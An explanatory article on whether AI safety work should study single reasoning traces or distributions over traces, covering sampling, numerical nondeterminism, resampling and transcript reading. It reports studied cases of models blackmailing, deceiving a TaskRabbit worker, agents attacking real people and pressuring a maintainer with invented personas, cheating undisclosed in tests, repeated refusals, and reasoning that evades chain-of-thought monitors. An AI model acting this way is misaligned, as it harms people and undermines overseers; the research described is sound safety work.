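# Single reasoning traces and distributions over traces in AI safety analysis

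## How a language model produces a reasoning trace

A large language model is a program that continues text. Given some text, it computes a probability for every possible next fragment. Software around the model picks one fragment, adds it to the end, and runs the model again. A *reasoning model* is a language model trained to write intermediate text, called a *reasoning trace* or chain of thought, before it answers a question or takes an action, such as sending an email or running a command. A *rollout* is one complete run from the prompt, through the trace and any actions, to the final answer.

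Safety researchers read traces because a trace often contains a plan before the model carries it out. But the model usually picks each fragment of text partly by chance, so the same prompt can lead to a different trace on the next run, and sometimes to a different action. Researchers disagree about whether to study a single trace or the whole range of traces the model could have written, with their probabilities. Part of the disagreement comes from confusion about how the model produces the text.

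### From scores to a trace

The fragments, called *tokens*, are words, parts of words and punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary of tens or hundreds of thousands. At each step the network computes a score for every token. A function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. *The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026), a tutorial on why AI agents vary from run to run, uses a toy example of a customer-service agent with four possible next tokens, which are to look up the order, escalate the case, ask for clarification or deny the request. Their scores of 2.5, 1.35, 1.0 and −1.0 become probabilities of 0.637, 0.202, 0.142 and 0.019.

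The probability of a whole trace follows from the chain rule. For a prompt x and a trace of tokens w₁ to w_T,

P(w₁, …, w_T | x) = P(w₁ | x) × P(w₂ | x, w₁) × … × P(w_T | x, w₁, …, w_{T−1}).

The *distribution over traces* is the collection of these products for every trace the model could write. There are too many traces to list: with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁹⁴ sequences of just twenty tokens, and according to OpenAI's developer guide, its reasoning models generate from a few hundred to tens of thousands of tokens per response.

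Drawing from the distribution is easy, however. Aboulalaâ (2026), in *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models*, points out that if one draws the first token from its probabilities, the second from its probabilities given the first, and so on, the finished text is an exact draw from the joint distribution.

### Temperature, top-p and greedy decoding

In practice, people adjust the probabilities before sampling a token. *Temperature*, written T, divides every score, so the probability of token v becomes exp(z_v/T) / Σ exp(z_u/T), where z_v is its score and the sum runs over all tokens u. Low temperatures favour the most likely token, and high ones flatten the distribution. The toy probabilities above use T = 1. When Hydari and Iqbal halve the temperature, the chance of looking up the order rises from about 64% to 87%, and the chance of denying the request drops from about 2% to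 0.1%. When they double it, the chance of a lookup falls to 45% and the chance of a denial rises to about 8%.

*Top-p sampling* sorts the tokens by probability, keeps the smallest leading group whose probabilities add up to at least p, and rescales that group to sum to one. With p = 0.9 and temperature 1, this leaves the toy agent with its first three tokens, which have a combined probability of 0.981, so it can no longer deny the request at this step. The cut is used because rare tokens accumulate over a long text. Aboulalaâ calculates that if implausible tokens hold 3% of the probability at each step, a text of 500 tokens will almost certainly contain at least one, and the model conditions everything afterwards on it. The cut also affects safety work, because a behaviour that can begin only with a rare token has a small probability under plain sampling and zero probability under top-p.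 A distribution over traces therefore depends on both the model and its sampling settings, and a reported rate means little without those settings.

*Greedy decoding* takes the most probable token at every step instead of sampling, and the result is called the *greedy trace*. Sampling approaches greedy decoding as the temperature falls towards 0. At exactly 0 the formula would divide by zero, so software that accepts that setting generally switches to greedy or near-greedy decoding.

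The greedy trace is not always the most probable trace. Suppose a trace consists of two sentences, and treat each sentence as a single choice, as though it were one token. The first sentence is A with probability 0.40, B with probability 0.35, or C with probability 0.25. The most likely second sentence has probability 0.50 after A and 0.90 after B. Greedy decoding chooses A and then its most likely continuation, which gives a trace with probability 0.40 × 0.50 = 0.20. The best trace through B has probability 0.35 × 0.90 = 0.315. No trace that starts with C can have a probability above 0.25, so the trace through B is the most probable overall. Greedy decoding misses it because it chooses the first sentence without taking into account the probabilities of the second.

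Beam search gets closer to the most probable text by extending several partial texts at once. For open-ended writing, that text is typically short, bland or repetitive, according to Aboulalaâ. Sampling also rarely produces it. Similarly, if a coin lands heads nine times in ten, the most likely sequence of 100 tosses is all heads, but it comes up only about once in 38,000 attempts, while an ordinary sequence has around ten tails.

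### A worked example

Keep the three openings, drop the second sentences, and let each rollout run on to an action that is either harmful or harmless.

| First sentence | Probability | Chance of harm afterwards | Contribution to harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.40 | 0.02 | 0.008 |
| B | 0.35 | 0.50 | 0.175 |
| C | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.075 |
| Any | 1.00 | | 0.258 |

Greedy decoding opens with A. Suppose it then continues to a harmless action, as 98% of sampled rollouts from A do. Someone who runs the model at temperature 0 sees no harm, and under ideal conditions repeating the run never changes the result. But the *misbehaviour rate* is the share of rollouts that contain the bad behaviour over a stated set of prompts and settings, and it is 25.8% when this prompt is the whole set. About 97% of the harmful rollouts begin with an opening other than A.

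The numbers are invented and show only that such a gap is possible. The gap can also be in the opposite direction. If the greedy continuation of A were one of the harmful 2%, a run at temperature 0 would make a rare behaviour look certain.

Sampling at a low temperature is also not equivalent to greedy decoding. Applying a temperature of 0.5 to the choice of opening alone changes the three probabilities to 0.46, 0.36 and 0.18. If the later chances of harm stay the same, the misbehaviour rate falls only to 24.1%. At a temperature of 0.1 it is still about 12%, because the initial probabilities of A and B are so similar.

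### Why temperature 0 can still vary

A commercial service can return different text for the same prompt sent twice at temperature 0, even though greedy decoding is deterministic in theory.

The underlying cause is rounding. Computers keep a limited number of digits and round after each operation, so the order of additions affects the result. In floating-point arithmetic, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ gives 0, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) gives 0.1. In September 2025, Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* argued that results vary mainly because of changes in the size of the *batch*, the group of requests a server processes together. Batch size changes with traffic, and the processor's routines choose their order of summation partly by batch size. A user's scores can therefore shift in their last digits because of other users' requests at the same moment. A common explanation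 is that graphics processors run many calculations in parallel and finish them in an unpredictable order. The paper argued that this misses the main cause, since the model's computation repeats exactly when the server's whole workload repeats exactly.

Such a shift usually doesn't change which token is chosen, but it can when two tokens are almost equally probable. *Stochastic CHAOS* (Joshi, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2026) gives the hypothetical example of a recipe that calls for "sugar, flour, and", where the next word is "eggs" with probability 0.500 or "butter" with probability 0.499. A tiny change reverses their order, so greedy decoding picks "butter" instead, and all the later text builds on that word.

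The effect is easy to observe. Thinking Machines Lab asked a large open model, Qwen3-235B, to talk about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature 0, with its reasoning mode off. This produced 80 distinct completions, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 gave it as "New York City". When the team switched to routines that sum numbers in the same order regardless of batch size, all 1,000 completions were identical. These routines were slower in a separate test, where a workload took 42 seconds with an improved version of them and 26 seconds without them.

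*How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty, 2026) compared a small model's top token at 32,640 positions when it processed the same texts alone and in batches of 32. The top token changed at 62 positions (0.19%), and in every case the two leading scores had been within 0.05 of each other. Small rates add up over a long text, however. On a set of school mathematics problems, in a coarser number format, 53.8% of generated sequences differed somewhere between the two conditions. In one sweep, texts of 512 tokens showed no disturbance at any batch size tested, while texts of 256 tokens showed it at more than half of all steps, so a test that used only the longer texts would have missed the problem.

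Sampling and numerical variation are therefore distinct reasons that traces differ. Sampling is deliberate, and a user can switch it off where the service allows. Numerical variation comes from the hardware and serving software, and it persists at temperature 0. It also occurs at higher temperatures. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) treats it as a shift in the token probabilities, which would slightly change the distribution that a sampler draws from.

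A sampled trace can also be repeated token for token if the model, prompt, settings, numerical conditions and random seed are all fixed. This is because the "random" draws come from a deterministic generator, which produces the same draws from the same seed. An agent's rollout is harder to repeat because it also depends on the outside world. In Hydari and Iqbal's customer-service case, a few different tokens turn an order lookup into an escalation, and the order database can change between two runs even if the seed is the same.

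### Starting from a prefix

A researcher can keep the first part of a rollout, the *prefix*, and have the model generate the rest again. The *prefix-conditioned distribution* is the probability of each possible continuation, given the prompt and that prefix. Adding up the probabilities of all continuations that end in the same outcome gives the probability of that outcome. In the example, the chance of harm is 0.258 before the model has written anything, 0.02 once it has written A, and 0.50 once it has written B. The 0.258 is the average of the chances of harm after A, B and C, weighted by how often each opening occurs.

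Nobody can compute these probabilities exactly for a real model, so researchers estimate them by *resampling*. They generate n rollouts from the prefix, count the k that end in the outcome of interest, and use k/n as the estimate. If the true probability after B is 0.50, an estimate from 100 rollouts will be within five percentage points of it about two-thirds of the time.

In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) applied this to a test scenario in which models resort to blackmail. They collected 20 traces that led to blackmail from each of four reasoning models, then ran 100 rollouts per sentence at temperature 0.7 and top-p 0.95, regenerating the text from that sentence's position onward. A fifty-sentence trace would need 5,000 rollouts. The method requires stopping and restarting a model in the middle of its reasoning, and all four models had openly available weights.

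Outside researchers mostly cannot control how the leading commercial models sample text or restart them partway through their reasoning. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide* tells developers to leave out temperature and top-p, and the service rejects any request that supplies the opening of the model's reply. For the earlier Claude Fable 5, AWS's *Claude Fable 5* page lists 1.0 as the only allowed temperature. OpenAI returns summaries of the reasoning and withholds the raw text, and from GPT-6.2 onward its service also discards stored reasoning when someone edits the earlier conversation. Outside researchers can still send these models the same prompt many times and count the outcomes, but they need the company's cooperation to get Claude Fable 5.2's greedy trace or to restart either company's model from a chosen sentence of its reasoning.

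### Four objects that share a name

When people talk about "what the model does" on a task, they may have any of four things in mind.

1. The greedy trace is a single text, which the model and the prompt determine, give or take the numerical effects above. In the example it opens with A and ends harmlessly.
2. One sampled trace is a single draw. In the example it ends in harm with probability 0.258, and a reader who has only that trace cannot tell whether it was a common one or a freak. Where a service samples, as most do, its logs consist of these.
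3. The distribution for one prompt covers every trace the model could write in reply, with probabilities. It fixes the *elicitation probability*, the chance that this prompt produces the behaviour in a single draw: 25.8% here.
4. The distribution over many prompts adds a second source of variety, because someone has to decide which prompts to include and how heavily each one counts. Put the example prompt in a test set with nine others that never lead to harm, weight all ten equally, and the misbehaviour rate is 2.58%, although the model's response to the first prompt has not changed at all.

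It is easy to confuse a sampled trace, the greedy trace and the distribution over traces. An engineer who takes a trace from a deployment log and calls it the model's reasoning on that prompt has only one sample, which may look nothing like the greedy trace. A large test set can mislead in a less obvious way. Suppose an evaluator runs 1,000 different prompts once each at temperature 0. The traces vary only because the prompts do, so the evaluator hasn't measured a distribution over traces for any prompt. If every prompt had the structure of the example, the evaluator would record no harmful rollouts, while sampling one run of each prompt would produce about 258.

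## The case for studying the single trace

Some researchers who work from a single trace want the greedy one, because anyone with the same model, prompt and numerical conditions should get the same text and can check a claim about it. Thinking Machines Lab called reproducibility "a bedrock of scientific progress" and treated variation at temperature 0 as a fault to fix.

Others want the trace that occurred, usually a sampled one from a log, because they have to explain something that happened in that rollout. In *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, divides oversight into three tasks: auditing a model's propensities before deployment, monitoring its behaviour in use, and investigating incidents afterwards. An investigation starts from one trace, but auditors need more than one to establish what a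 model tends to do.

### The rollout that did the harm

When an agent deletes a customer's database, it does so in one rollout. The customer wants to know which instruction triggered the deletion, whether a warning appeared, and when someone could have stopped it. Investigators can often answer these questions from the log of that rollout, but not from other texts the model might have written.

The trace also helped produce the harm, because each token a model generates depends on the text it has already written. In the worked example above, harm is far more likely after opening B than after opening A, so finding B in the log helps an investigator explain the harm.

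But the investigator only knows that B mattered because the example gives the chances of harm after the other openings, which a log doesn't contain. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, advise evaluators to avoid causal claims from logs unless they also run an experiment or something close to one. The log may also lack the relevant reasoning. In AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, models that broke the rules of a hacking test often wrote nothing about it in their traces. One of them, Claude Opus 4.7, decides how much to write before each action, and rarely wrote any reasoning before the one that broke the rules.

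This argument for studying a single trace applies only when that trace is the one that occurred. The greedy trace in the example ends harmlessly, so it can't explain a harmful rollout that began with B.

### Proof that a behaviour is possible

In July 2026 AISI ran a hacking exercise on simulated networks 122 times, using seven models. It had left internet access on and switched off the developers' misuse filters. AISI's *Incident Report*, published in August, describes 19 actions in 10 of the runs that went beyond the exercise and targeted real people and organisations. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of them. In the worst case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to press the maintainer to approve it, but the maintainer refused. AISI wrote that it could not yet say how likely such behaviour was in other settings, but that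 the behaviour was "possible, sustained, and new", and that this alone warranted attention.

A single harmful rollout refutes the claim that a model never behaves harmfully under given conditions, but no number of harmless rollouts can prove that claim. Even after 300 harmless rollouts in a row, the misbehaviour rate could still be as high as about 1%, at the 95% confidence level.

The proof gives almost no information about the rate. If one of 100 independent rollouts is harmful, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.03% to 5.4%, a roughly 200-fold range. AISI had ten such runs out of 122, but this doesn't establish a rate of 8%, because the runs mixed seven models and weren't independent. Most of the 19 actions belonged to one line of activity by one agent, which left accounts and instructions online that later agents found and used. In some runs, an error in the task prompt had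 also led the agent to believe that no permitted solution existed. Investigators learned this by reading the transcripts, and the count is easy to misread without it.

A few cases are enough for some purposes. Kirgis and colleagues give the example of an evaluator looking for coding agents that delete databases. Such events are rare, and a person can easily check each suspected one, so the evaluator should worry mainly about missing some.

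Any trace, including a greedy one, can serve as an existence proof. A harmful greedy trace is convenient because others can try to regenerate it without knowing a random seed. But greedy decoding is a weak way to search for harm, because it gives only one text per prompt and can miss even a common harm, as it does in the worked example.

### Why evaluators read transcripts

Evaluators of AI agents usually report a pass rate, the share of tasks or attempts that succeed. AISI's *Transcript analysis for AI agent evaluations*, a post from October 2025, lists what a pass rate may not show: why an agent failed, whether it did something unsafe along the way, whether better tools or prompts would have helped it, and whether a software bug interfered.

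AISI illustrated the problem by running nine models ten times each on 71 hacking tasks, which produced 6,390 transcripts. Staff first read some of the failed attempts on ten tasks and noticed that one model, labelled B4, kept refusing and typed its refusals into the tool for submitting answers. They then counted across all the transcripts and found that about 30% of B4's attempts ran to roughly 800 messages, and that 95% of the model's own messages in those attempts were versions of "I'm sorry, but I can't comply with that". B4 had called the submission tool 60,000 times in 710 attempts. Someone looking only at the pass rate would have put these failures down to lack of skill, when B4 had not tried the tasks.

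Kirgis and colleagues found a similar problem in τ-Bench Airline, a test in which agents act as airline customer-service staff. The usual score is the share of tasks that an agent completes in all five attempts. They read logs and found faults in 25 of the 50 tasks, including wrong database entries and reference answers that contradicted the airline's written policy. When they removed those tasks, the average score of 13 models rose from 20.8% to 40.0%.

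They also argue that an evaluator on a fixed budget gets more information from reading a few logs closely than from spending the money on more runs. That is a judgement, but the airline test supports it, because extra runs on a faulty task repeat the fault and only make the wrong score more precise.

Both studies also relied on many rollouts. AISI decided what to count by reading traces, but it needed the count to learn that B4's refusals were common. Kirgis and colleagues chose which logs to read by looking for tasks that nearly every agent failed and that stronger agents failed relatively more often. They object to relying on scores alone, not to repeated sampling.

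Transcript reading is an argument for studying traces that occurred, since a bug or refusal affects a score only if it happened in a scored run. It is an argument for studying greedy traces only when the evaluator ran the test at temperature 0. The temperature 0 setting in AISI's case study was for the separate language model that scanned the transcripts, where a fixed answer is an advantage.

### When the text carries the computation

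A trace would be poor evidence if the model had settled on its answer before writing the reasoning. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, argue that on hard tasks the model must do at least some of its reasoning in the trace. Nearly all leading models are transformers, networks that pass each token through a fixed stack of layers. Information can move up the stack and forward to later tokens, but it can get from a higher layer back to a lower one only if the model writes a token and reads it back. The model must therefore use the text as working memory for any calculation with more successive steps than the stack allows.

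According to Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues (2026), in *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary*, Emmons and colleagues concluded from this in 2025 that a monitor can detect what a model is doing when the model cannot reach the answer without written reasoning. In their own tests, detection was perfect or close to it. Earlier experiments had found that a hint in the prompt could change a model's answer without appearing in its trace. Emmons and colleagues replied that those models could have answered without writing anything, so the text may have been a rationalisation.

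Bürger and colleagues accept the distinction but think it is too coarse. A model diagnosing a patient might need the text to convert laboratory values into familiar units, then account for the patient's age in one unwritten step. To test this, they gave models hard diagnosis problems and kept the cases where a model had less than a 1% chance of answering correctly without a trace. They then compared how often the model was right with and without a given fact about the patient. If it is right 50% of the time with the fact and 40% without, the fact must have contributed to at least a fifth of the correct answers. On one task, the patient's sex influenced at least 19% of correct answers by this measure, and a clinical attribute influenced at least 24%. The traces almost never mentioned either influence.

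A trace can be necessary for an answer and still omit something that shaped it. The experiment can't identify which individual answers the fact influenced, so Bürger and colleagues make claims only about distributions of traces. They expect Emmons and colleagues' argument to hold where the misconduct itself takes many consecutive steps of reasoning. That would cover an elaborate plan to deceive someone, but not a bias that needs only one step. Korbak and colleagues add that some dangerous actions may need little reasoning, and that a model might use words in ways people can't decode.

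The range of tasks that require written reasoning is also shrinking. Pachocki and colleagues (2026) at OpenAI found in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* that models that predict text better before any further training also reason better without a trace. The Chinese technology news service 凤凰网科技 reported in *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026) that, in AISI's tests, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes, without written steps. The limit for the models AISI had tested before was about 6 minutes.

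Where the argument holds, it applies equally to greedy and sampled traces, because each contains reasoning the model used to reach that trace's answer. A greedy trace can't show how the model reached a different, sampled answer.

### Repeatable results at low cost

The best argument for the greedy trace comes from debugging. Suppose an engineer rewrites one line of an agent's instructions and the agent stops asking for permission before it deletes files. If the engineer sampled one run before the change and one after, the difference may be due to chance. With greedy decoding and fixed numerical conditions, the new line must have caused the difference. Even Joshi and colleagues, who oppose deterministic output as a general goal, call exact repeatability extremely valuable for debugging, checking that an update has broken nothing, and some scientific audits.

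Thinking Machines Lab adds that people who tolerate small unexplained differences may overlook real faults. In one of its training experiments, the software that generated text and the software that trained on it computed slightly different probabilities for the same words, and the model's performance collapsed partway through. Training went smoothly when the probabilities matched exactly, though a standard statistical correction also prevented the collapse. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes how the developers of SGLang, a program for running language models, built on the lab's method.

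However, a greedy trace also depends on the equipment used to produce it. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, presented at NeurIPS 2025, found that greedy output can change with batch size and with the number or version of graphics processors, and that the problem was especially marked in reasoning models. Two laboratories with different hardware may therefore get different greedy traces for the same prompt. And since a recorded random seed makes sampled traces repeatable too, greedy decoding mainly saves people from recording and sharing the seed. A repeatable difference may also be trivial. If two openings were almost equally probable before the engineer's edit, a slight shift in their probabilities can change which one greedy decoding picks and produce a very different trace, although the distribution has barely changed.

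A single trace takes less compute to obtain than a distribution, whether it is generated greedily or taken from a log. A greedy trace takes one run, and a logged trace already exists. In AISI's hacking tests, one attempt could use 2.5 million tokens, and resampling a trace sentence by sentence multiplies the token use. Reading traces is also fairly cheap. AISI paid about £30 to have a language model check 90 long transcripts for one kind of statement, or about 33 pence each.

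### Anecdotes and selection

The main objection to studying single traces is that vivid transcripts are poor statistical evidence. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau et al., 2025) compares research on scheming, in which an AI system covertly pursues goals its developers don't want, with the attempts to teach apes language in the 1960s and 1970s. A chimpanzee called Washoe signed "water bird" on seeing a swan. Researchers collected such moments without asking how often they would occur by chance. The field collapsed after the psychologist Herb Terrace recorded every exchange with his own chimpanzee, Nim, and found that the trainers had been prompting the signs without realising it.

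Summerfield and colleagues' example from AI is a story about GPT-4, which reportedly hired a worker through the website TaskRabbit to solve a test meant to keep out bots, and pretended to be blind. They point out that a researcher suggested TaskRabbit and did the browsing, and that the full transcript is not public. They accept that anecdotes can reveal a risk. But a tennis player who wrongly calls one serve out may be cheating or mistaken, and only repetition can distinguish the two. They ask researchers to publish, with each example, how often the behaviour occurred and under what conditions.

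The objection defeats any claim about a model's tendencies that rests on one transcript, but it is much weaker against a claim that a behaviour can occur at all. The maintainer who received malicious code needed protection whether the agent was disposed to deceive or the sampled tokens were a matter of bad luck. Deciding how much to spend on that protection does require a rate. AISI, where Summerfield and colleagues work, partly met their standard in its incident report, which gave the number of runs, catalogued all 19 actions and described the errors in AISI's own set-up.

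Using the greedy trace also limits selective reporting. A researcher who samples 1,000 rollouts from a prompt can publish the most alarming one, but at temperature 0, with the numerical conditions fixed, there is only one trace to publish. The researcher can still try 1,000 prompts and report the worst result. Traces from real incidents have a different selection bias, because investigators see only the incidents that someone detects. AISI's inquiry began when its security team noticed data leaving through Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from. An agent that had used an ordinary connection might not have set off that alert.

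## The case for studying the distribution of traces

Macar and colleagues call it "fundamentally inadequate" to interpret a reasoning model from a single trace. The calculation behind one token's probabilities is fixed, and researchers can follow all of it. But a whole trace usually depends on hundreds or thousands of random token choices, so chance is part of how a reasoning model reaches its answer. In *Thought Anchors*, Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025) had already described the original trace as "just a single sample". In the version of their argument presented at ICLR 2026, a machine-learning conference, Macar and colleagues tell researchers to study "a distribution of possible trajectories elicited by a given prompt".

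Their main concern is with causes. If a sentence in a trace led a model to commit blackmail, then blackmail would have been less likely without that sentence. The size of the effect is

P(blackmail | prefix, this sentence) − P(blackmail | same prefix, a different sentence).

A single trace containing a given sentence provides one sample with that sentence and none without it, so it can't show the sentence's effect. A handful of runs isn't much better. If the sentence raises the chance of blackmail from 30% to 60%, a comparison of five rollouts with it and five without it will show no increase about a quarter of the time.

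### Three kinds of stability

Joshi and colleagues make a broader argument. They object to Thinking Machines Lab's view that variation in a model's output is a fault, because a model defines a distribution over texts and a single fixed output hides the rest of it. Joshi and colleagues separate three goals that people may have in mind when they ask for a stable model:

- *Bitwise determinism* means that the same prompt always produces exactly the same output.
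- *Distributional reproducibility* means that individual outputs can differ, but each kind of output keeps the same frequency when someone repeats the experiment with new random seeds or on other hardware.
- *Semantic stability* means that the wording can differ, but the meaning or outcome stays the same, even if the prompt changes slightly.

In the worked example with openings A, B and C, greedy decoding under fixed numerical conditions is bitwise deterministic and produces the same harmless text every time. If two laboratories each sample 1,000 rollouts instead, both will usually count between about 230 and 286 harmful ones, so the result is distributionally reproducible. But the model is not semantically stable under sampling, because about a quarter of its rollouts end in harm. A test for identical greedy output would not detect this instability.

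Joshi and colleagues want the second and third goals to be the default, and would keep bitwise determinism for tasks such as debugging. Their disagreement with Thinking Machines Lab is smaller than it looks, because they include greedy decoding in their definition of bitwise determinism, while the lab's fix addresses rounding errors and also works with sampling. A researcher can therefore have both a distribution and traces that others can repeat exactly.

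Their evidence on general language tasks is also weaker than their conclusion. They reworded questions from four tests in GLUE, an older benchmark of language understanding, without changing the correct answers. For 17 models, most of them now old, they divided the average accuracy on the reworded questions by the accuracy on the originals. For one Claude model, this ratio was 0.79 to 0.82 with greedy decoding and 0.85 to 0.91 with sampling. The greedy score used one answer per question, while the sampling score used the majority vote of ten, so some or all of the gain may come from voting. A majority vote also discards the minority answers, which are often the ones that matter for safety. Their claim that greedy tests understate the risk from jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards, is more relevant here.

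### The argument in three premises

The argument for applying this view to safety has three premises:

1. Safety claims are about future runs.
2. Future runs are draws from a distribution.
3. A statement about draws needs a distribution.

The first premise is true of a decision to release a model, since the company has to predict what the model will do for its customers, but it is not true of every safety claim. An investigator who wants to know which files an agent deleted last Tuesday is asking about the past, and may find the answer in the log.

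The second premise holds for most use of the leading commercial models. Users of Anthropic's latest models can't switch sampling off, and a user's table on OpenAI's forum, *Request for Compatibility Matrix*, reports that the company's reasoning models generally don't allow sampling settings either. OpenRouter's *Claude 5 Sonnet Migration Guide* warns that requests can include a temperature but it has no effect. A developer who requests temperature 0 through OpenRouter could easily mistake a sampled trace for the greedy one.

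A company that runs an open model at temperature 0 may not need a distribution over traces, because each prompt then has only one trace, apart from rounding effects. But the company can't predict which prompts its customers will write, so it still needs a distribution over prompts.

Sampling several traces per prompt matters because they can lead to different behaviours. *Predicting Future Behaviors in Reasoning Models Enables Better Steering* (Kortukov, Komorowski and colleagues, 2026) tested this with four open models and six sets of prompts, covering behaviours such as refusing a request, flattering the user and obeying instructions hidden in a document. The researchers sampled ten responses to each prompt at temperature 1 and recorded whether the behaviour occurred. Between 23% and 88% of prompts, depending on the model and the set, led to the behaviour in some responses but not in others.

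On the other prompts, all ten responses agreed, so any one trace would have shown the same outcome. But ten matching responses are weak evidence that the outcome is certain. If a behaviour has a 5% chance of occurring, ten samples will miss it about 60% of the time. Agreement alone also doesn't support Kortukov and colleagues' suggestion that on these prompts the model has effectively decided before it starts to reason. For example, a model that adds up a long column of figures correctly ten times out of ten may still need to write out the working.

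The third premise is true of claims about how often something happens. It is too strong as a general rule, since one harmful trace shows that harm is possible. It also overstates the difficulty, because a claim about how often a behavior occurs requires only the probability of that behavior, not the full distribution.

A researcher can estimate the chance of harm without listing every trace, by sampling rollouts and counting the harmful ones. Macar and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can fully specify the distribution, but this estimate doesn't require it. If the true chance is p and the sample has n rollouts, the standard error of the estimate is √(p(1 − p)/n), which is at most half a percentage point for 10,000 rollouts. The error doesn't depend on the number of possible traces, just as the accuracy of an opinion poll hardly depends on the size of a large country.

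The reply works less well when researchers don't know what they are looking for. If one trace in 10,000 contains a strange and dangerous plan, a sample of 1,000 traces has about a 90% chance of including none. The researchers could put an upper limit on how common such plans are, but they would have no reason to look for them.

### Branches, maps and rates

Researchers who study distributions do so in three main ways, which answer different questions.

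One group of studies resamples from points inside a single trace to show how the chance of each outcome changes as the trace goes on. Macar and colleagues do this for blackmail, and *Answer-Distribution Trajectories* (2026) does it for the final answers to reasoning problems, at selected points in each trace. This helps researchers find where a rollout went wrong. But every branch begins with part of the original trace, so a researcher who starts from opening A in the worked example may learn nothing about what happens after opening B.

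Branching also requires outcomes that vary. Macar and colleagues chose Qwen3-8B for a study of job applications because the model's answers varied considerably, and then used eight prompts to which it answered yes about 46% of the time on average. If a model did the same thing in every rollout, resampling would give each sentence an effect of zero, even if the model needed the reasoning to reach that outcome.

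A different approach is to collect many traces for one prompt and turn them into a map. *Global CoT Analysis*, a project supervised by Neel Nanda, one of Macar's co-authors, generated 1,000 traces for each prompt. It cut the traces into short steps and grouped steps with the same meaning, such as "1+2=3" and "2+1=3". Each group became a point on the map, and each trace became a path between points. The maps were about one thirty-fifth the size of the original traces.

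To test whether the maps had kept useful information, the researchers cut off about 100 traces at random points and resampled each one 150 times to find how often it led to a correct answer. They then tried to predict those frequencies from the map. Over six test puzzles, the map had the lowest average error of the methods they tried, but it did only about as well as Google's Gemini 3 Pro after reading 20 of the traces. Several other methods did worse than always guessing 50%. The researchers wrote that none of the methods performed very well.

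Simpler maps showed only the model's overall strategies. One puzzle was to find how many binary digits are needed to write the base-16 number 66666. In some traces, the model converted the number to decimal and compared it with powers of two, while in others it used the fact that each base-16 digit stands for four binary digits. In many, it switched back and forth between the two strategies to check the answer. A reader of one such trace could see the switching, but couldn't tell whether it was typical or whether the model had other strategies.

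The researchers concentrated on mathematical puzzles, where they most expected clear patterns, so it is not yet known how well such maps would work for deception or sabotage. One of their examples suggests a use in safety. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 the instruction "Ignore this instruction and explain why", and the model treated it as a test in about half of 150 rollouts. A researcher who read only one rollout would have been about equally likely to conclude that the model saw the instruction as a test or that it didn't.

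The remaining approach is to estimate rates over many prompts, as Kortukov and colleagues did before they looked inside any trace. A company can use a rate to predict how often a behaviour will occur, which it cannot do with a branch or a map of one prompt. A rate does not explain why the behaviour occurs. The approaches can also be combined. In their study of job applications, Macar and colleagues generated 500 traces for each version of each prompt, resampled once from every sentence, and grouped similar sentences across traces. They could then estimate the average effect of a kind of sentence without resampling any single trace heavily.

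### Which distribution?

A more serious objection is that a model has no single distribution over traces. The probabilities change with the temperature, the prompt and the *scaffold*, the software that gives an agent its tools and standing instructions. For example, Joshi and colleagues sampled at temperature 0.7 and Kortukov and colleagues at temperature 1, so they could have found different rates even if they had tested the same model on the same prompts.

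The usual reply to the objection that the rate depends on the settings is that researchers should report it under the settings customers will use. Engineers can measure a car's braking distance for a stated speed and road surface, even though it varies with both. The objection also largely applies to the greedy trace, which changes with the prompt and the scaffold too. Using the greedy trace avoids the choice of temperature only by fixing it at 0, a setting that many customers can't select.

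The reply is hard to carry out. A company knows its own sampling settings, but its customers write their own instructions and connect their own tools. Joshi and colleagues add that a provider may change the model behind a name without telling anyone, so an old measurement may describe a model that is no longer in use. At best, an evaluator can test several likely combinations of settings, instructions and tools, and publish the rate for each. If the rate is near 25% in all of them, the choice hardly matters, but if it ranges from 1% to 25%, no single figure can safely summarize the results.

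### The cost of sampling

Studying a distribution can take a great deal of computing. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) collected 1,800 responses from each model and resampled 50 times at every reasoning step. If a response had 20 steps on average, that would come to 1.8 million continuations per model. Kortukov and colleagues resampled only ten times after each sentence, which takes less computing but gives much less precise estimates. In one of their examples, the estimated chance of complying with a request was 70% when the response began "Okay, so I need to" and 40% when it began "Alright, so I need to". With ten continuations each, that means seven complied in the first case and four in the second, a difference that would often arise by chance.

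Macar and colleagues say that the main limitation of their method is the amount of computation it needs, and that it currently suits later analysis better than live monitoring. They expect to reduce the computation by choosing more carefully which sentences to resample. Kortukov and colleagues tried to avoid resampling during use by training a *probe*, a simple statistical model that takes the network's internal values as input, to estimate from an unfinished trace how likely a behaviour was. The probe correctly classified the likelihood as above or below 50% in 64% to 91% of cases, depending on the model and the behaviour. Its estimates of the likelihood were typically off by 10 to 30 percentage points. The probe makes a single trace more informative than its text alone, although training it still required resampling many traces.

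Some outside researchers can't restart a commercial model partway through its reasoning, even with a bigger budget. For example, Anthropic returns Claude's reasoning to developers in encrypted form, and for some accounts it rejects requests if anyone has changed the messages before that reasoning.

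## Is the greedy trace representative of the others?

A researcher who can use only one trace needs to know how well it represents the others. That depends on which features have to match, because two traces from the same prompt can differ in wording, method or outcome.

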